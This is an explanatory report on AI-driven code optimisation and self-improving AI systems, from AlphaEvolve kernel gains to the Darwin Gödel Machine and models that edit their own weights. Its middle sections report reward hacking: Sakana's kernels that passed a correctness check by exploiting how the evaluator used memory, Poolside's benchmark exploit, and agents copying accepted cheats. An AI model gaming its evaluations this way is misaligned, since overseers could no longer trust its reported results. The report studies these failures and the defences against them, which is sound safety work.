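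A speed-up of 1.25 times would still cut the time a model needs by a fifth, which is valuable to a company that serves millions of users. But these tests covered running finished models, and training may offer less room for improvement. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured how a 14-billion-parameter language model's training time was spent. About 64 per cent went on matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they considered already optimal. Another 18 per cent went on updating the weights, where the chip's memory speed is the limit. Only 16 per cent was left for AI-written kernels to improve.

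They then used how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a faster kernel, and how much faster it was, to estimate the likely gain. Their result for training is 2.4 per cent, but this appears to use the success rate from a separate set of kernels for recommendation systems, where the model did better. The same calculation gives about 1.2 per cent with their results for general-purpose kernels, where 22 of 56 attempts were faster and the median speed-up was 1.235 times. AlphaEvolve achieved a similar gain for Gemini, but by improving matrix multiplication, which Agarwal and colleagues left out.

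Agarwal and colleagues' low estimate depends on assuming that the most heavily used kernels have no room for improvement. When they measured a 70-billion-parameter model generating text, those kernels took 86 per cent of the time. Making all of them 1.07 times as fast, the average gain of the new FlashAttention kernel on Blackwell, would save 5.6 per cent of the total time. Agarwal and colleagues expect only 1.3 per cent from improving the other kernels in that model. The most valuable targets are therefore the kernels that experts have already worked on longest, and it is not yet clear how much further AI can improve them.

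### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic runs the same test of this kind of skill on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports a speedup of about 70 times for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026.

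Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A 52-fold speed-up means that more than 98 per cent of the original running time was avoidable. The code a company uses to train its main models is probably far less wasteful. The 52-fold result doesn't conflict with the 23 per cent gain on Google's kernel, because that gain was an improvement on experts' work.

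The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with people, because all of them start from the same code. In 11 months, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled researcher achieved in half a day to far above it. But Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in several weeks.

Such tests have also become less informative about AI research as a whole. In its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated research tasks. It still publishes the scores but no longer relies on them to judge whether AI is dramatically speeding up its research, which it now tries to assess more directly.

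### One-off savings and better optimisers

A faster kernel saves compute in every later training run that uses it, but neither that saving nor the recovered data-centre capacity grows by itself. Each raises Google's effective compute once, by about 1 per cent or less. The encryption speed-up is even less relevant to self-improvement, since it does not contribute to making AI models.

The gains compound only if they also improve AlphaEvolve itself. Google could use the saved computing to build a better Gemini model, but savings of 1 per cent would probably have little effect. Faster attention kernels could also reduce the computing needed for each of the thousands of requests AlphaEvolve makes to a language model. Google DeepMind has not reported whether AlphaEvolve's own models use the improved FlashAttention code.

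The time saved for engineers may matter more. If tuning a kernel takes days instead of months, the same team can tune many more kernels and get new chips working efficiently sooner. Researchers can also try new network designs without waiting for someone to write fast code for them. This speeds up the whole development cycle even when each saving is small, though people still have to decide how to use the extra time.

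Anthropic's test shows that Claude models got much better at optimising code between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, but not why. Over that period Anthropic could also draw on more computing power, new data and its researchers' ideas, and the test cannot separate their effects from that of code improved by earlier Claude models. Evidence of a self-reinforcing loop would have to show that earlier gains caused at least part of the later one.

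In its 2025 paper, Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve's gains in its own infrastructure and models "moderate" and said the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve took "on the order of months". With gains of that size, such a loop would add little. If each round made training 1 per cent faster, training would be 22 per cent faster after 20 rounds. If each round also made the next round's gain 1 per cent larger, so that the second round added 1.01 per cent, training would be about 24 per cent faster. At six months per round, 20 rounds would take ten years.

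## What do the humans in the loop do, and what goes wrong without them?

In an AlphaEvolve run, people choose the problem, write the evaluator, supply the seed program and advice, check the winning program and decide whether to deploy it. The search in between is automatic. The main technical reason to keep people in these jobs is evaluator gaming, where a program raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task any better.

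### The human jobs in one project

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes what the team had to correct during Google's project on encrypted data. The team first had to find the right problem. It began with polynomial multiplication, a small operation inside the encryption method, but improving that operation alone did not make the whole method faster. The team then let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the code and scored each version on how long the method's full central operation took. At this stage, that time fell from 10 milliseconds to 5.6.

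The team used code that experts had already optimised as the seed program, and chose which parts AlphaEvolve could change. They had to open up enough code to leave something worth improving, but not so much that AlphaEvolve could weaken the encryption. The prompts described the encryption method and the chip, including its memory sizes and speeds. Each prompt also included one of four standing suggestions, such as finding a new way to keep computing while waiting for memory.

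The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the correct answers. It scored only the programs that passed, based on their speed on real TPUs. For searches that could also change the encryption's settings, the team added a check that breaking the encryption would still take around 2<sup>128</sup> operations. The first evaluator did not test every entry of a small lookup table, so the team extended it to test them all. They concluded that only strict and comprehensive tests prevent gaming.

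A programmer then reviewed the best program before merging it into the original library. This review required expertise. One of the winning changes cut the running time by more than 40 per cent by removing a conversion between two number formats. It worked because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, which the existing format can represent exactly. If someone later changed the encryption's settings and the numbers went outside that range, the faster code could give wrong answers, and a reviewer would not know this from the test results alone.

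Deployment is a separate decision, and it can take several steps for a program that runs across a whole company. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs to machines before the rollout, then measured the savings afterwards and found that they matched the simulator's prediction. The formula could do only limited damage because it ranked machines that the scheduler had already found able to run the job. Google DeepMind also preferred the formula to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers could read and debug it.

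Google has sold AlphaEvolve to other companies on general release since July 2026, and the division of labour there is much the same. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes an engineering director at the software company JetBrains as saying that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

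### From assisted coding to end-to-end self-improvement

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several arrangements, which differ in how much people decide.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal? | Who judges the result? | Who releases it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted coding | A person, one task at a time | A person reads and tests the code | A person |
| Hybrid pipeline with a human-written test | A person | The test scores every candidate and a person checks the winner | A person |
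| Hybrid pipeline with an AI-written test | A person describes the goal and AI turns it into a test | The test and AI reviewers, with a person checking summaries or samples | A person |
| Automated research | A person names a broad area and AI chooses the questions | AI | Usually a person |
| End-to-end self-improvement | AI | AI | AI, or a person who approves the finished system |

The encryption project belongs in the second row, but some uses of AlphaEvolve have moved towards the third. Google DeepMind built an assistant that drafts the seed program and the evaluator from a plain description of a problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this let mathematicians who rarely write code use AlphaEvolve. The drafts were sometimes wrong at first, so users ran quick trials and corrected them before starting a long search.

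Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes The AI Scientist, which fits the fourth row. The Tokyo company built it to generate research ideas, run the experiments, write papers and review them. It automates far more of the research process than AlphaEvolve does, but it produces papers, and producing a paper does not by itself amount to making a successor.

In the last row, people could still decide whether to release the system. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement covers an AI system designing and developing its successor, but leaves open who decides whether to use it. A company could automate all the research and still require a person to approve the release. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person can tell a good system from a bad one.

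### When review becomes a formality

An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. At 500 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, to read 30,000 programs of 1,000 lines each, but only two hours to read the winner. Human review is therefore practical only because the evaluator discards nearly all the programs first, and the reviewer has to trust that it discarded the right ones.

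Even the winning programs can become too numerous or too long to read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. The mathematicians mostly judged progress from score charts, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. AI-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to investigate.

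This is reasonable in mathematics, where anyone can often check the result without reading the program that found it. It is riskier when the program is the product. The payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks and, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, found deep rewrites that no engineer would have tried. Unfamiliar code like this takes longer to review than a one-line scheduling formula, and the engineers have less experience with how it might fail.

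If reviewers have no time to look for problems, or no authority to reject a program that scores well, their approval makes someone responsible but adds no information about the program. Spending more on reviewers can help for a while, but if the number of AI-written changes keeps doubling, the review hours needed double too, unless each review gets quicker.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said he expects programmers to check AI-written code with AI tools, possibly different ones from those that wrote it. This could let one person check much more code, but that person's judgement is then only as good as the tool's report. A tool built on a model similar to the one that wrote the code may also miss the same mistakes.

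### How programs game their tests

Evaluator gaming, which most researchers call reward hacking, can happen without a model intending to cheat. An evolutionary search keeps any program that scores well, including one that does so by exploiting a flaw in the test. If only one suggestion in 5,000 happened to exploit a flaw, a run of 20,000 suggestions would have about a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one that did. Once a program with the exploit gets a high score, the system uses it as a parent for new programs.

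The problem is older than coding agents. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that AI researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. Such exploits were also common in the mathematicians' AlphaEvolve experiments. One program, for example, changed the meaning of a basic operation that the evaluator relied on. Before each run, a second AI agent checked the experiment's design for known weaknesses. It caught many, but new exploits still appeared. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator, so protecting an evaluator from changes is not enough to prevent gaming.

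The best-known case in AI code optimisation came from Sakana. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system that translates PyTorch operations into kernels for Nvidia chips and then evolves faster versions. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a standard benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. Some kernels appeared to run more than 50 times as fast. Sakana also released over 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

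Within days, outsiders tried and could not reproduce some of the speed-ups. One found that some kernels had avoided the correctness check by exploiting the way the evaluator used memory. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 401* that the system had in effect marked its own homework. Sakana acknowledged the exploit, said its system could also find others in the benchmark's tasks, and made the evaluator stricter, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster.

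Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws could distort results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the fake speed-ups were 50 to 120 times. In some tasks, a kernel could skip work that the test did not depend on.

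A few fake results can have this effect because an average is sensitive to extreme values. If 96 kernels out of 100 are 1.2 times as fast and the other four appear to be 50 times as fast, the average speedup is 3.15, while the median is still 1.2. A company that looked only at the average would think its kernels had become about three times as fast.

Large fake gains are also the easiest to notice. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at Poolside, an AI company, improved by 20 per cent on a programming benchmark over one weekend. Its score of about 64 per cent would have put it first in the public ranking. Staff were suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks, and they found that the test environment still contained project history that should have been removed. If the exploit had raised the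 score by only 1 per cent, the size of the saving AlphaEvolve made in training Gemini, they might well have taken it for ordinary progress.

Poolside's case also matters because the gaming occurred during model training. A gamed kernel wastes computing time or gives wrong answers, but engineers can replace it. Training that rewards gaming can change the model's weights, so the model may keep looking for shortcuts in later tasks.

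### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have many agents work together and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test.

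Among agents built on one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round of working in teams, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the tests they can see. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

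Teammates' examples had an even larger effect. After a cheat appeared in the team's shared record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who could see it cheated, probably because the record gave them a working method as well as a sign of what the team allowed.

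The habit partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared without the old conversation.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Warnings worked less well once a team's record listed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label.

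These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Most real tasks offer an honest way to score well. The results also varied by task and model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

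AlphaEvolve's prompts resemble the shared record in that they show the model earlier programs with their scores, though Vaid did not study evolutionary coding agents. If a program gets a high score by gaming its evaluation, the prompts will show it to the model as a successful example. Removing the program from the database as soon as someone discovers the exploit should therefore work better than marking it as rejected, though its descendants may contain the same exploit.

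### What better checks catch and miss

The simplest response to gaming is a stronger test. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that starts each task from several different states, varies the inputs and measures speed in more than one way. They also had language models look for errors before the hardware tests. The models were right 82 per cent of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80 per cent about memory errors and 73 per cent about numerical errors. These results came from sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The models can save testing time, but they make far too many mistakes to replace the tests.

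Other researchers now filter Sakana's published kernels before comparing their own results with them. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and, if it failed, moved on to the next fastest.

Adding more tests usually cannot cover every case. The encryption team could check every entry of its lookup table because the table was tiny. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Random tests check a sample of these inputs, but they vary only in the ways their designers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench had passed a kernel that did not coordinate its parallel threads properly.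 The benchmark varied the numbers in its inputs, but not the inputs' shape or memory layout, or the hardware.

Held-out checks test the winning program on cases that the search never used, so they are good at catching programs that fit the original test too closely. Pelleriti and colleagues used private tests to rescore programs from their competitive programming runs and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its rating on the private test fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

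*Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues that Sakana's benchmark lacked this kind of protection because it did not require kernels to work on input shapes outside the test set. But if both tests share the same flaw, a kernel that avoids the correctness check can avoid it on held-out inputs too, so the second test also needs separate code. Held-out cases also lose their value if people repeatedly use them to select the best programs, because the search then starts to fit those cases as well.

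Formal proof could go further by showing that a new program gives the same results as the old one for every possible input. An automatic checker that proves this could have replaced part of the human review in the encryption project, but the team describes building one as an unsolved research problem. For AlphaEvolve's faster attention code, Google DeepMind used random tests during the search, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

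Many AI kernels do not give the same results as the code they replace, because computers round numbers and changing the order of additions changes the rounding. A proof would then have to show that the difference stays within a limit, and someone would have to choose that limit. A proof also covers only the property that people wrote down, so encryption code that is proven to give the right answers can still leak secrets through how long it takes to run.

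All three methods work best when people can state exactly what a program should do. A new kernel, for example, should do the same calculation as the old one in less time. But a new language model is supposed to behave differently from its predecessor, so developers can't check it by proving that the two are equivalent. They have to decide which differences are improvements. They can test the model on held-out tasks, but to choose those tasks they have to judge what the model is for.

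## What have systems that rewrite themselves achieved?

Since 2023, researchers have built AI systems that rewrite their own code and, more recently, their own weights. Several have become clearly better at programming or research tasks, but none has yet shown improvement that reliably speeds up.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting program that relied on formal proof instead of tests. *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that starts with axioms about its hardware, its entire code and its goal, expressed as a score called utility. Part of the code searches for a proof that a rewrite would be useful, and when it finds one, the machine makes that rewrite. The machine can change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

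The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. In theory, this stops the machine from making a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

The design is impractical because people can almost never prove that a change to a real AI system will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on the task and on how the underlying language model responds to it, so a tool that helps one agent may hinder another. A proof would need axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights will behave on tasks nobody has written yet. Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result, which is feasible but can give the wrong answer.

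### Rewriting the scaffold

Most self-rewriting systems change only the scaffold, the code that gives a language model its tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold is an ordinary program, so having a coding agent edit it is much faster and cheaper than training a new model.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) was an early example. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, and asks a language model for better versions. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. STOP judges each new improver by how much it improves programs for other tasks, and uses that improver in the next round. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, presumably because their bad edits damaged the improver used in the next round.

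The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applied the idea to a complete coding agent. It starts with a simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
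2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents attempt 200. Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is low.

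After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. For example, one gave the agent a tool for replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and pick the best answer.

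Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents were never used to improve others. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version kept no archive and always edited the latest agent, so one bad edit made further progress harder. The full system beat both. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

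The gains carried over to other models and tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent using the same model. It also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never attempted during the search. But a single run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later systems changed how the search uses its results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), considers how well an agent's descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on results from many tasks and from other branches of the family tree, whereas the earlier system based each edit on a single failure.

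In each round of ELITE, from November 2026, a language model proposes seven changes to an agent and writes a separate version for each. It then reviews a summary of each version that runs, reads the full code of a few, and combines the changes it judges compatible into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm that this agent runs, but ELITE doesn't test agents on programming tasks during the search, so it doesn't measure whether the new one programs any better.

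*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using the same starting agent and the same DeepSeek model. The Darwin and Huxley machines guided their search with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of software problems, and raised their scores on those tasks from 60 per cent to 86.7 and 88.3 per cent. ELITE reached 85.6 per cent without using them to guide its changes. On two other benchmarks, ELITE's agents gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the others stayed within 1.3 points of where they started. ELITE took about 5 hours and $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin machine.

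These results suggest that much of the Darwin and Huxley machines' gains came from fitting the 60 tasks. The effect was weaker with a Qwen model, where the Huxley machine gained 6 and 8 points on the other benchmarks and ELITE gained 8.7 and 11.3. The Darwin machine's gains had carried over much better in 2025. This may be because its agent then started at only 20 per cent and had more basic faults, and fixing those helps on any programming task.

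AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a small model to reach a high score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran it for eight days at the company Weco AI (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). A second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, each of which had to beat the current agent on hidden data with the same budget. The final agent explores several strategies at once instead of always refining the leading solution, and its prompts are up to 50 times shorter.

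This agent matched or beat Weco's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. One of them, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. The agent also gamed the evaluator less often on a separate set of kernel tasks, at a rate of 32 per cent compared with 55 per cent for the original agent. But Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in this run, so the results show that AI can improve an AI research agent, not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

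### Generating training data

A system can also improve by generating its own training data. The best-known success is AlphaZero, which played chess and Go against itself and learned from the results. As it grew stronger, its games became better training data. A program can apply the rules to determine exactly who won each game with almost no computation, however strong the players become. The opponent also improves at the same rate, so the games stay challenging.

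AlphaZero's learning method did not improve along with its play. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such self-play systems keep a fixed learning algorithm that people designed. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that AI can improve a great deal without human examples when it has a perfect evaluator, but not that it can find better ways to learn.

Language models can get similarly clear feedback on some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, but not on most. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play experiment in which a language model judged its own answers. The model accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

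Even when the new data helps, the gains may not build on one another. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training examples and chooses the training settings. Ordinary training then changes the weights. But SEAL discards the new weights after each episode, so the improved model never writes the next set of examples.

### Editing the weights directly

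In Zhang and Li's own system, SELFWRITE, the model changes its weights by writing a program, with no training step. It first answers 500 mathematics problems and compares its internal activity on the ones it got right and wrong. The program might then, for example, weaken a pattern of activity that is more common in wrong answers. The model makes eight separate attempts at the program per round. If the best edited model scores higher than the current one on a hidden set of problems, it replaces the current model and writes the next round's edits.

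Unlike the scaffold systems, SELFWRITE changes the base model, and each accepted edit builds on the previous ones. The gains were small. After five rounds with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the hidden set had risen by 2.5 points. That figure is probably too high, because picking the best of eight attempts also favours lucky ones. On a separate test not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

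In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) achieved more with an older Qwen model of the same size. In each session, the model could inspect its weights, try out changes and then submit an edit or withdraw. It withdrew in five of eight sessions. The best of its three submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, from about 57 per cent.

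That edit raised one setting throughout the network, so the length limit cut off fewer answers. In one case, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Much of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit rather than from better mathematics, though a user would still benefit.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the later edits did not build on the earlier ones.

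The smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 billion and 9 billion broke themselves. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. As with STOP, a model had to be fairly capable before it could improve itself.

### Changing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that turns an agent's failures into a proposed feature, which was written by people. Hyperagents remove this restriction by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program that can edit all of its own code. The language model still stays fixed, as do the rules for choosing which agents to modify in the main experiments.

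To test whether the improvement procedure itself got better, the researchers first evolved hyperagents on two tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for training robots. They then had the evolved procedures produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each procedure stayed fixed for 50 rounds, so any difference in the results had to come from what it had gained earlier. The original procedure and agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine typically achieved no improvement. The evolved hyperagents, which had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of earlier versions' performance, achieved large improvements.

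This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can get better at improving. However, the original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing that. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a more demanding test, which they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps of AIDE² do the rewriting, and compared it with Weco's human-built agent doing the same job. Each ran the process three times, from the same starting agent. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with so few runs this could be luck.

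### What testing costs

Testing can use more tokens than everything else a self-improving system does. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, gave six agents the same two series of tasks, 105 in software and 89 in a computer terminal, and counted all the tokens they used. Three of the agents tested changes to their scaffolds or written skills before adopting them. Testing took between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the tokens these three used for improvement, and they used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves.

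A much simpler agent kept one short set of notes and revised them after failures, without ever testing the revisions. It matched or beat the accuracy of all three while using 65.6 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average. Some of the differences in accuracy were tiny, such as one task out of 89, but the token savings were large throughout.

The short series of tasks put expensive methods at a disadvantage. A company that uses an agent for millions of tasks could recover the cost of testing even if each improvement was small. But some of the spending was wasted regardless of scale, because between 24 and 53 per cent of what the three agents spent on improvement went on changes that no later task used.

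When Ren and colleagues had ELITE test its seven versions and keep the best one instead of combining them, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 85.6 to 91.7 per cent. Its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by 3.3 and 7.3 points, though they ran ELITE this way only once. Without even basic checks that an agent runs properly, ELITE finished slightly below its starting score.

### Do the rounds compound?

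If self-improvement compounds, later rounds should bring larger gains or take less effort. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 give little sign of this.

| System | Did the base model change? | Rounds | Did gains transfer? | What happened in later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | 80 | Yes in 2025, much less in the 2026 comparison | Kept improving, with some dips |
| AIDE² | No | 99 proposals, 7 accepted | Yes, to four benchmarks | Two changes accepted in the first 6 proposals, five in the next 93 |
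| ELITE with DeepSeek | No | 10, with 5 accepted in the run studied | Yes, to two benchmarks | 21.7 points from the first accepted change, 5 from the other four together |
| ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 10, with 6 accepted | Yes, to two benchmarks | 1.6 points from the first accepted change, 6.7 from the next two, 3.3 from the last three |
| SELFWRITE | Yes | 5, with 4 accepted | Slightly, to new problems of the same kind | Gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points |
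| Fan and colleagues' system | Yes | 8 separate sessions, 3 edits submitted | Yes, to new problems of the same kind | Edits did not build on one another |
| Hyperagents | No | 80 to 100 | Yes, to a new subject | Kept improving, but no acceleration established |

Shrinking gains do not prove that a system is getting worse at improving. An agent that already solves 82 per cent of its tasks cannot gain another 22 points, however good its method has become. In coding, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) finds that repeated revision by AI agents levels off, just as the work of human programmers did before they had AI tools.

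Rising scores can mislead too, because test results vary by chance. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts any that beats the best score so far, it will accept about 4.2 of them on average, assuming the errors in the scores are independent. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted changes is therefore poor evidence of progress. Better evidence for AIDE² is that its final agent also improved on benchmarks that were not used to select changes.

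To test fairly whether an improvement procedure has itself improved, researchers can give an early and a late version the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find that the later version's advantage keeps growing. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 had compared an earlier and a later version under these equal conditions.

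The survey by Wen and others concluded in September 2026 that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Later results support that conclusion. SELFWRITE passes its improved weights on to the next round, but its gains mostly shrank. ELITE made self-improvement much more efficient but did not show that later rounds work better than earlier ones. But most of these experiments kept the language model fixed, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a company used each improved system to help train a more capable model.

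## Can AI choose what to try next?

In nearly all of these self-improvement experiments, people chose what to improve and wrote the test that measured it. A system that made its own successor would have to do both itself. Hassabis thought the systems of 2025 could not yet act on a request as vague as one to make a better version of themselves.

The request is vague because it leaves out almost everything an AlphaEvolve user supplies. It doesn't specify which part of the system to change, and no single score shows whether a language model has improved. A new network design might improve programming but worsen writing, or help a small model but not a large one. Someone has to break the request into narrower questions, decide which ones deserve computing time, and notice when a result is misleading.

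AI researchers call this skill research taste. In July 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said that taste separates great scientists from good ones and would be one of the hardest things to reproduce. He thought coming up with a really good conjecture was harder than solving one. In his view, a good experiment splits the possible explanations roughly in half, so researchers learn something useful whatever the result. He doubted that simple search on top of a language model would be enough for that.

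His view had changed little by January 2026, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because their results can be checked, while coming up with the question was much harder. He thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients", and that it was unclear whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was on stage with him, was more confident. Amodei expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up the next generation, and found it very hard to see this taking longer than a few years. He mentioned chips and training time as limits, but did not mention taste.

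### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste: choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once someone else has set the problem. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. An example task, which they left out of the benchmark, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them becomes as good as possible at predicting well-written text.

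The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. In the example, a sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of the text with no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments. The model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

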